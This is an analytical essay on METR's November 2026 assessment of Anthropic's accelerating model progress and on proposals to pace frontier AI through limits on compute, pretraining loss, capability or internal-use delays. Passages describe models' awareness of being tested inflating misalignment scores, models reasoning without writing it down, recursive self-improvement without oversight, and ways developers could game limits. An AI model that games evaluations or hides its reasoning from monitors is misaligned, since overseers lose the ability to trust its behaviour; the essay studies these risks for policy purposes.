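METR's assessment of Anthropic, dated 5 November 2026, is the fullest test so far of whether a laboratory's inputs explain its outputs. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and held about 15 interviews. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens, which it used mostly to analyse data.

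METR saw figures on pretraining and reinforcement learning, including the training compute for each, and benchmark scores of unreleased models. It also saw data on headcount and AI usage, along with Anthropic's own analyses of acceleration and forecasts for future models. Outsiders normally have access to almost none of this information.

The main output metric was AECI, Anthropic's internal index. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) gives the recent trend as 29 points a year, so the earlier trend must have been about 15.

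METR's overall judgement allows a slightly wider range than the interval. METR thinks Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but wouldn't be surprised if the figure were 1.3 or 3 times. This caution is justified because the interval covers only the uncertainty within one analysis. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable choices gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and 1.1 would mean hardly any acceleration.

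Including models from all developers reduced the estimate to 1.4. METR offers two explanations. The scores of Anthropic's earlier models may be too low, which would make later progress look faster, or Anthropic may tune its models less to benchmarks than its competitors do. A laboratory catching up with its rivals would produce a similar gap, as in the dispute over Mythos Preview.

The test wasn't blind, since METR started work four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, when everyone already knew that recent scores were high. The unreleased models partly make up for this, because two of them finished training during the assessment or shortly before it ended, and their scores supported the steeper trend.

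### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR estimates that AI is responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, and stresses how uncertain that is. Between the two trends, the pace rose from 15 to 29 points a year, an increase of 14. At 80%, AI would account for about 11 of those points and other causes for 3. Without the additional help from AI, Anthropic would have progressed at 18 points a year, so AI would have raised the pace by a factor of about 1.6.

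That factor is below 1.9 because it leaves out the other causes. It would be somewhat higher in a comparison with a laboratory that had never used AI, since researchers already had some help from AI before October 2025.

The timing fits a gradual change better than a sudden one. METR thinks factors other than AI probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025, and that AI's contribution has grown since. The Automation Index supports this, because Claude led under 1% of the work in February 2026, months after the scores had begun to rise faster. AI-led research therefore can't have started the acceleration, though AI could have started it by helping with research that people led. According to Infobae, Anthropic's staff told METR that most of their progress still came from people leading research with AI's help.

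The index rose after the acceleration had started, so the share of work led by Claude would not have given early warning of it. A measure that also captured AI assistance might have done better, but nobody has published one that goes back to 2025.

METR also had informal polls from Anthropic's internal chat. According to The Indian Express, staff who used the most capable internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive, roughly double what they had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because respondents had put little effort into their answers and because an individual's productivity gain isn't the same as the acceleration of a whole company.

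The 12-fold figure doesn't strictly contradict METR's estimate. With an exponent of 0.3 for labour, it would raise research output 2.1-fold, close to the observed 1.9. With an exponent of 0.7, it would raise output 5.7-fold, and the models' failure to improve much faster would need explaining. Because the figure fits the data under only one of several plausible assumptions, it can't be used to choose between them.

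### Why the estimate may be too high or too low

AECI consists of benchmarks, which tend to use tasks that a program can check. METR warns that the index may therefore exaggerate real improvement. METR's later evaluations, by Kinniment and colleagues, add to this concern because models did worse on tasks that required judgement. Deciding which experiment should get a month of compute is such a task, and it may matter more to research than writing another well-specified piece of code.

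METR also thinks progress from 2023 to 2025, the comparison period, may have been unusually slow, which would make the current speedup look larger than it is. If the normal pace was 18 points a year instead of 15, the current pace is only 1.6 times normal.

On the other hand, progress could speed up further as AI takes over more research tasks. The 1.9-fold speedup is an average for the year since October 2025. If the pace had climbed steadily from 15 points a year to 43 over that time, it would still have averaged 29, but Anthropic would have ended the year at almost three times its old pace.

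METR saw no evidence of a major bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would stop progress over the next 12 months. It has little confidence in this conclusion, because its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment. As thezvi points out, Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so readers can't assess the conclusion for themselves.

### The redactions and Anthropic's reply

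Anthropic had the right to redact any information that wasn't public, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether the findings depended on it. The findings did depend on the redacted material, which included most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it had taken out confidential details that could help its competitors develop AI faster.

METR published a table of the evidence it could and couldn't discuss, and admits that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal. The evidence it couldn't discuss might not have settled the matter, because much of it had several plausible interpretations and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to combine it.

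Sam McCandlish replied the same day in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that AI was speeding up research by an amount that is hard to determine. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but thought revealing the exact causes would be commercially harmful and would help other developers go faster, increasing the risks that worry METR. He also pointed out that METR's project is separate from Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators and began before it.

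The argument is reasonable for the causes of the speed-up but less convincing for totals such as the yearly growth in training compute, from which a competitor would learn little about how to train a better model.

McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis "in the coming weeks", including where it stands against its safety policy. Jared Kaplan's article of 4 December covers part of this, giving the AECI scores and pretraining losses of several internal models. The AECI score rose 16.4 points from Fable 5 in June to the internal model of November, or about 39 points a year. An error of 3 points in each score would change that rate by about 10 points a year in either direction, so the rate is compatible with METR's figure of 29.

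Anthropic had already published one estimate of its acceleration, in its risk report of August 2026. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of that report. The public version said the speed-up from AI was "not yet" a factor of two, while the private version gave a central estimate of just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." Using the private figures, METR calculated an implied acceleration of 1.97 from one leading indicator.

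A reader of the public version could have imagined anything from 1.2 to 1.9. METR found that this version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR still agrees with the company that catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR's Ajeya Cotra went further after reading the November assessment, judging that Anthropic had already passed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety policy, according to thezvi.

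### A jump or a steeper slope

METR's chart can be read in more than one way. dprkay redrew it without trend lines and with different selections of models, partly out of concern that the original lines influenced how readers saw the data. A substantial jump at Mythos, followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one, also fits the data quite well.

In round numbers, the two readings give the same gain between October 2025 and October 2026. A steady trend of 29 points a year adds 29 points. Six months at the old pace of 15 points a year, a jump of about 9 points, and six months at 24.5 points a year also add about 29 points. That jump is larger than the roughly 5 points by which Mythos Preview exceeded Anthropic's earlier trend, but measurement error could account for much of the difference.

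If the jump came from a larger model and won't happen again soon, the forecast gain for the following year is about 24.5 points instead of 29. Progress would still be much faster than before October 2025.

The unreleased models make a jump alone unlikely, but they may not be fully separate evidence. dprkay noticed that two of them have the same dates as public models and score only 1.6 to 1.7 points higher, or about three weeks of progress on the recent trend. They may be different versions of the same pretrained model. If so, they add less evidence for a steeper slope than separate models would.

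Expectations before the assessment differed widely too. thezvi reports that METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. thezvi himself found the result unsurprising and thinks, from a simple extrapolation, that full automation of AI research is possible within a year. That extrapolation is weak evidence because it relies on one change of slope, whose size could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3. But the result itself is less likely to come from wishful interpretation, since METR's own staff hadn't expected it.

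### What the result means for compute

METR is confident that faster scaling of training compute didn't cause the acceleration, and the size of the acceleration makes this believable. Ho and colleagues found that, for Llama models, ten times the compute adds about 9 index points. At that rate, for compute alone to supply the additional 14 points a year, a laboratory that had been increasing its training compute fourfold a year would have had to increase it more than 100-fold a year. METR saw the compute figures and would almost certainly have noticed such an increase.

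Someone who tracked only Anthropic's training compute would therefore have missed a near doubling in the pace of progress. Fourfold growth in compute still adds about 5 points a year on the Llama slope, which would be a third of Anthropic's earlier pace and a sixth of its current one. Compute could have contributed steadily in both periods without explaining why progress was faster in the second.

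METR's public statement also covers only training compute. Experiments and the AI agents that help with research may have received more compute than before. Agents run on chips, so part of research labour has moved from the payroll to the compute budget. Development compute would include this work if the laboratory counted internal use of its models as research. Development compute could have grown faster during the acceleration even while training compute followed its old trend, but Anthropic has published no figures that show whether it did.

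The result also does not show that progress would continue at the same pace if compute stopped growing. In the formula for research output with an exponent of 0.5, halving experimental compute cuts output by 29%, even if researchers and agents do as much work as before. If the laboratory also had to run half as many agents, output would fall further. Anthropic's compute kept growing throughout the period METR studied, so the data from that period cannot be used to test what happens when growth stops.

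## Checking reported numbers and choosing one for a limit

Nearly all the recent input figures for closed models come from the companies that built them. This became more of a problem in autumn 2026, when people inside the industry began to call for limits. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed that developers in democratic countries agree on limits to the rate of unchecked AI progress. In an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, employees of AI companies asked governments to pace development. A company that slows down wants to know that its rivals have slowed down too, so a limit needs a number that others can check.

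### What each kind of evidence can confirm

Chip sales, satellite images and power data all measure capacity. For example, if images of a data center show enough cooling and power equipment for 140 megawatts, and each H100 chip needs 1.4 kilowatts including its share of the cooling and networking, the site can run about 100,000 chips. In 90 days at 40% utilization, they could perform about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP with 16-bit numbers. An outsider could therefore reject a claim that the site trained a model with 10²⁷ FLOP in that time. But the same images can't show whether the laboratory trained one model with 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, ten with 3 × 10²⁵, or none because it was serving customers. Electricity readings would show when the chips were busy, but not what work they were doing.

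A regulator enforcing a limit wants proof that a laboratory used less compute than the limit. Physical evidence of capacity shows the most the laboratory could have used, so it provides that proof only for developers whose total capacity is below the limit.

Companies can report almost anything, including their plans, but outsiders have to trust what they say. On 30 November 2026 Amodei published a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, and announced that Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Tech Trenches objects in *Same Song, New Ticker* that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see the run begin.

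The claim has some support. Anthropic's prospectus for its stock-market listing, filed on 26 October, already mentioned a delay of more than a month, and a false statement there would carry legal risk, so Anthropic probably did move a date. It is less clear how much this slowed the company, because smaller research projects continued. Amodei concedes that they will make up part of the lost time, but by no means all of it. A laboratory that spends six extra weeks on experiments may also start its large run with a better recipe.

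A legal duty to report adds penalties and fixed definitions. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (Fist, Khan and colleagues) describes two bills introduced in the US Congress in mid-2026. The FRONTIER Act would require developers to send the Department of Commerce confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from internal use of their models, and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The AI Incident Reporting Act would cover internal models that have shown, unprompted, that they can materially accelerate or automate AI research. Officials would learn about models that never appear in a release calendar. But the provisions described concern risks and incidents, so they would do little to confirm a company's compute, losses or training dates.

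Evaluators inside a laboratory can look at the job logs, the date a run ended, and the category an engineer assigned to an experiment. Amodei proposes giving them ongoing, employee-like access, and compares them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. He considers this the key step for verifying any commitment on pace. Anthropic has since begun working with such evaluators.

Evaluators can confirm that a reported number follows from the company's records. They would find it harder to tell whether the records are complete, and they would have to check a sample of jobs instead of every job. The public then has to trust the evaluators, as it had to trust METR when Anthropic redacted most of METR's best evidence.

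Pretraining loss allows a more direct check. An evaluator could run the pretrained model on their own private text and calculate the loss without learning how the laboratory trained the model. There is no equivalent check for training compute, because nobody can reliably work out from a finished model how many operations its training used.

### What disclosure costs

Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* says laboratories usually treat pretraining metrics as trade secrets. In OpenAI's essay on its losses, Pachocki acknowledges that publishing them shows competitors more clearly where the company stands. He did so anyway because he thought shared safety measures were more urgent.

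Some reported numbers reveal more to competitors than others. A competitor who sees a loss of 0.732 learns that such a model is possible, but not which data or methods to use. That knowledge has some value, since followers progress faster when they know a goal is reachable.

Fist and colleagues, who write for the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, make a similar distinction. They think most leading developers in the US and China already understand the industry-wide technical metrics, so publishing them would hardly change who is ahead, though details of a new breakthrough may be less suitable for the public. They still recommend that publication of the scientific information be voluntary, and would reserve legal mandates for risk management. Companies would then decide whether to publish the most useful input figures, roughly as they do now.

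Anthropic listed on 19 November, and a newly listed company normally limits its public statements for a few weeks, in Anthropic's case until 14 December. Section 11 of the US Securities Act lets investors sue if a prospectus left out an important fact. thezvi worried that if Anthropic published its losses, investors could ask why the prospectus hadn't included them, and expected the company to wait until the middle of December. Kaplan published them on 4 December, so securities law was evidently less of an obstacle than it seemed, at least for a chart whose values nobody can compare directly with another company's.

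### How laboratories could stay within a limit

A measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to influence it, an observation known as Goodhart's law. Kaplan applies it to pretraining loss, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, but every candidate for a limit has the same problem:

| Limit on | An easy way to comply without slowing down | What would make this harder |
|---|---|---|
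| Training compute of one model | Train several smaller models, or spend more compute when running the model | Count compute for the whole laboratory |
| Compute for capabilities research | Record the work as safety research or product development | Broad definitions and checks of job logs |
| Time between releases | Keep new models for internal use | Date models by the end of training and first internal use |
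| Pretraining loss | Choose a test text that the model predicts badly, or shift effort to reinforcement learning | Private test texts held by an outsider |
| Capability score | Test the model with weak tools or a small budget | Outside testers with the best available tools |
| Share of research led by AI | Have a person formally approve each step | Outside ratings of a random sample |

A company can stay under a per-run limit by splitting a run. Three specialist models trained with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP each would all be below a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, although together they would use 2.7 × 10²⁶. A limit on the whole laboratory's compute prevents this, but it gives the company a reason to argue about how its work is categorized, so Westover and Sheffield prefer a broad definition of capabilities work.

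Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) point out in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that a model could be extremely capable without ever using the letter Z. Suppose 1% of the tokens in the test text contain a Z, and a developer trains its model to make each of them about 22,000 times less likely. The loss on each of those tokens rises by 10 nats, so the average loss rises by 0.10. A developer whose model had a loss of 0.72 would now report 0.82 and comply with a rule against going below 0.80, though the model predicts the other 99% of the text as well as before.

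An evaluator who examined individual tokens would notice this trick at once, but would have a much harder time detecting that a developer had trained on slightly less text of the kind used in the test. Larsen and colleagues still consider loss harder to manipulate than a promise to write a convincing safety case, because a loss is at least a concrete number.

### Training compute

In 2024, Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler made a detailed case for compute thresholds. More compute tends to produce more capable models, which can do more harm. A developer can estimate the compute before training begins, and outsiders can partly check it. Because large runs are expensive, a high threshold exempts small developers. Heim and Koessler wanted to use the threshold as a first filter for choosing which models to examine more closely, and thought other evidence should determine what a developer has to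 do next.

Sara Hooker argued the same year that the relation between compute and risk is uncertain and keeps changing. Smaller models often outperform larger ones from a year or two earlier, so a threshold can soon miss the models lawmakers meant it to cover. She preferred thresholds that are updated as the field changes, combined with other measures of risk.

Later evidence supports Hooker on fixed limits. Ho and colleagues estimated that efficiency improves sixfold each year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take 1.7 × 10²⁵ in a year and 2.8 × 10²⁴ in two. To hold capability constant, a regulator would have to cut the limit by a factor of six every year, without knowing whether the right factor was closer to 2 or to 50.

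McCandlish's disclosure about Anthropic suggests that the problem already exists. 机器之心 reports him saying that people tend to overestimate the compute behind Anthropic's models. If his figure of less than 10²⁶ FLOP includes later training, models that advance the frontier are falling below the threshold in California's SB 53. The law would still cover Anthropic if it had trained any model above the threshold, but a limit applied to each model separately would not have covered the models below it.

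In a 2025 essay, Toby Ord argued that thresholds on training compute lose much of their purpose if developers improve results by using more compute after training, letting a model work longer on each question. A model below the threshold can then do what previously required a larger one. He found the consequences harder to predict if laboratories use the extra compute as part of training, for example by generating better answers and training the next model on them.

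Both have since happened, with reasoning models and reinforcement learning. A careful count of training compute can include the attempts a model generates during reinforcement learning, but the compute that customers or researchers use to run the finished model would need a separate limit.

A compute limit also slows progress less than its size suggests. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that US laboratories could give up a large share of their compute and lose less ground than many expect, because each step in capability requires multiplying the compute used. Going by the Llama slope, a laboratory that halved the compute for its next model would lose roughly 2.7 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, or a little over two months of progress at the frontier's pace of 14 points a year. The loss would be larger if the limit also covered experiments.

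Most of these objections don't rule out Heim and Koessler's filter, because its errors do less harm than a limit's. If the filter catches a harmless model, the developer has to do some unnecessary testing, whereas a limit would stop the developer from training it at all.

### Pretraining loss

Pachocki proposes that developers agree not to go below a certain loss until they reach a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behavior, such as a successor to today's monitors that read a model's written-out reasoning. He expects further transformative capabilities at losses of 0.68 to 0.70 and wants a first limit, but PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that he set neither a value nor a date for it.

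There may be little time to negotiate a limit. OpenAI's unreleased model had a loss of 0.732 in November. At the pace that Cotra and Denain fitted to OpenAI's models since February 2026, the company would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months and 0.68 in four. At the slower pace of the preceding years, it would take about a year and a half to reach 0.70 and more than two years to reach 0.68. The time available to set a limit therefore depends heavily on whether the faster pace since February 2026 is real.

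The main argument for limiting loss rather than compute is that developers can't get around a loss limit by improving their data or algorithms. A METR staff member who posts as Tenobrus, speaking in a personal capacity, was unsure that loss is the right metric for pacing but thought it much better than compute alone. Tenobrus's reason was that much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently. METR's Ajeya Cotra called loss "a natural metric to track and create limits around" in many possible schemes.

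凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) sets out three objections from Kaplan's reply. First, loss doesn't measure what reinforcement learning adds, so a limit on it would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Second, a developer could easily worsen its reported loss without weakening the model. Third, if only pretraining is limited, companies will put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a higher risk of behavior that people didn't intend. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and it has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

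He supports the last objection with misalignment scores from Anthropic's automated tests, which IT之家 lists. The scores fall as the pretrained model gets larger, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. If larger pretrained models do behave better, a limit on loss could hold back the best-behaved ones. Kaplan himself says the models' growing awareness of being tested complicates the picture, since it could improve the scores without improving the behavior.

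Kaplan also concedes, in Pachocki's favor, that models with stronger pretraining can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. That is a reason to tie a limit on pretraining to progress in monitoring. The objection about reinforcement learning is also weaker against Pachocki's actual proposal, a limit based on loss "and other measurements". Larsen and colleagues examined a simpler version, in which developers would train no models with a lower loss for at least the next few months. They judged that it would do some good, though less than other proposals, and could be part of a larger scheme.

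### Capability and automated research

Kaplan says "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight", meaning AI systems building their own successors unsupervised. He would track a model's overall capability after all its training, using an index such as the ECI, as well as its ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. His list partly answers thezvi's complaint in November that Anthropic preferred capability tests without naming a concrete metric.

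A capability limit applies to what a model can do, whichever stage of training produced it, and would have ranked o3 above GPT-4.5. But the laboratory can measure a model only after training it, and by then someone could steal the model or use it internally. If the measurement error is 3 points either way, a limit of 180 on Anthropic's index also couldn't reliably separate Fable 5.2, at 179.4, from the internal model of September, at 181.8.

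If a model's loss is low after pretraining, the laboratory could be required to run capability tests before it continues with reinforcement learning. Loss would then be used to time the tests, and it wouldn't have to be accurate enough to justify stopping a model by itself.

Fist and colleagues would base the limit on automated research instead. Governments would first specify the level of automation at which severe risks become likely. If a company passed that level, it would have an incentive to move resources away from the riskiest research, either to work that makes automation safer or to spreading the benefits of existing AI. This approach would target the process that most worries the people calling for a slowdown, and leave companies free to serve customers. Fist and colleagues aren't certain that pacing would do more good than harm, or how much automated research will accelerate capabilities.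 They want the preparations made now because the strategy can't work without them.

The measurements for a threshold based on AI-led research are the least developed of all. The closest is Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, in which the company's own model rates the work. If a person formally signed off on each project, the work could be rated as less automated even though people contributed almost nothing. A threshold based on AI-led research alone could also react too late, since the index rose only after Anthropic's progress had sped up.

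### Amodei's waiting period

Amodei's November essay outlines five principles for legislation, including a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that the limit could mean developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build its successors. The rule would regulate the time between the end of training and the first internal use for research, and outsiders can't see either date.

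At Anthropic's recent pace of roughly one large model every five and a half weeks, a 60-to-90-day wait would usually leave its researchers with a model one or two behind the newest.

Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day version. It exempts alignment, security and safety work, and Tech Trenches objects that the company itself decides what belongs in those categories. Dates are easier to check than FLOP, at least for an evaluator with access to the logs. But a laboratory could use an early checkpoint for research before declaring the training finished, so the rule would also have to cover checkpoints.

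Delaying a model's public release is a different policy from pacing, although headline writers can easily confuse the two. ChinaTalk doesn't count such a delay as pacing because it doesn't slow the growth of capabilities. The laboratory can still use the unreleased model to build the next one.

### A limit on inputs and a limit on risk

All these limits are meant to reduce risk, but none of them measures it. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) uses an economic model to show the consequences. In the model, a laboratory divides its growing compute among customers, capability research and safety research. Safety research builds up knowledge that makes later models less dangerous, but nobody knows how productive that research is.

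A rule that fixes the shares of compute determines when new models arrive, but the risk still depends on how productive safety research is. If the rule instead caps the monthly chance of catastrophe, the length of the delay can vary.

Gan's scenario starts when AI fully automates software engineering and ends when it outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. At full speed this takes 18 months, with a 75% chance that people irreversibly lose control of AI. The regulator wants to keep the risk close to a ceiling of 1% a month and can delay development by 12 months before a rival catches up. Without any safety research, the final model's risk would be about 57 times this ceiling. Reaching it therefore takes 5.8 halvings of the risk, or 17.2 months with all compute devoted to safety.

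A simplified calculation with these numbers compares 17.2 months of safety research, whatever it achieves, with research that continues until the risk is low enough:

| Productivity of safety research | Risk of the final model after a fixed 17.2 months | Months needed to reach the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Twice the assumed value | 0.02 times the ceiling | 9 |
| As assumed | At the ceiling | 17 |
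| Half the assumed value | 7.5 times the ceiling | 34 |
| A quarter of the assumed value | 21 times the ceiling | 69 |

Development can last 30 months at most, so the regulator can't keep both promises if productivity is below 57% of the assumed value. In the last two rows, development under the fixed period ends on time but produces a dangerous model, while development under the ceiling takes longer than 30 months.

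Growing compute makes a long delay more useful. In the scenario, compute quadruples each year, so a laboratory that spends a year on safety can then repeat the full-speed development path with an eighth of its compute instead of half, and use much of the rest for more safety research. One such policy leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe, at the lowest productivity for which it keeps both promises, and gives customers 13% less value over five years than they would otherwise have received.

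The same growth weakens a limit expressed as a share of compute. The AI Futures Project, which publishes scenarios and forecasts of AI development, gives an example in which at least 70% of compute serves customers and 25% goes to published safety research. That leaves 5% for capability research, a tenth of the 50% in Gan's full-speed scenario. But if the laboratory's total compute quadruples every year, that 5% will be as much compute as the original 50% after about 20 months.

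Slowing down doesn't reduce every kind of danger either. Gan counts two dangers separately, one for each month a capable model is in use and one for each step to a more capable model. A slower pace adds months of use and leaves the danger of each step unchanged, so the extra time helps only if people use it to make the models safer.

The two kinds of rule also differ in what a regulator has to observe. For shares of compute, it needs to know how the company classifies its work, which evaluators can check. For a risk ceiling, it needs the monthly chance of catastrophe, which third-party assessors would have to estimate without an agreed method. Even if correctly enforced, a ceiling of 1% a month allows a 26% chance of catastrophe over 30 months. Gan's numbers come from the AI Futures Project's judgments, not from measurements, so the model is better suited to comparing rules than to predicting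 their effects.

### What companies and governments have agreed

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with the White House on 29 September 2026. It relies on independent audits and internal controls (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*) and leaves the US with self-regulation. President Trump said of the companies, "They're going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*).

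At a meeting with US officials on 3 December, the companies agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor for model safety by the end of 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum standards for internal controls, and they aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. The White House's announcement includes no limit on compute, loss or capability. Altman has suggested that work on loss could contribute to the accord's shared standards.

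OpenAI's Altman and Greg Brockman also answered Amodei's second essay within hours. Webtekno's *OpenAI, "Yapay Zekâyı Yavaşlatma" Çağrısında Anthropic'e Destek Verdi* reports that they proposed limits on how intelligent AI may become relative to people, which developers could relax as they grow more confident in safety techniques. Companies would have to show adequate safeguards at each of a series of capability thresholds. Unlike Amodei, they proposed no mechanism to enforce the limits.

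US Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to go further, with a bill to outlaw AI that is too powerful for humans to control. To enforce it, officials would need a capability measure that works before anyone has built such a system.
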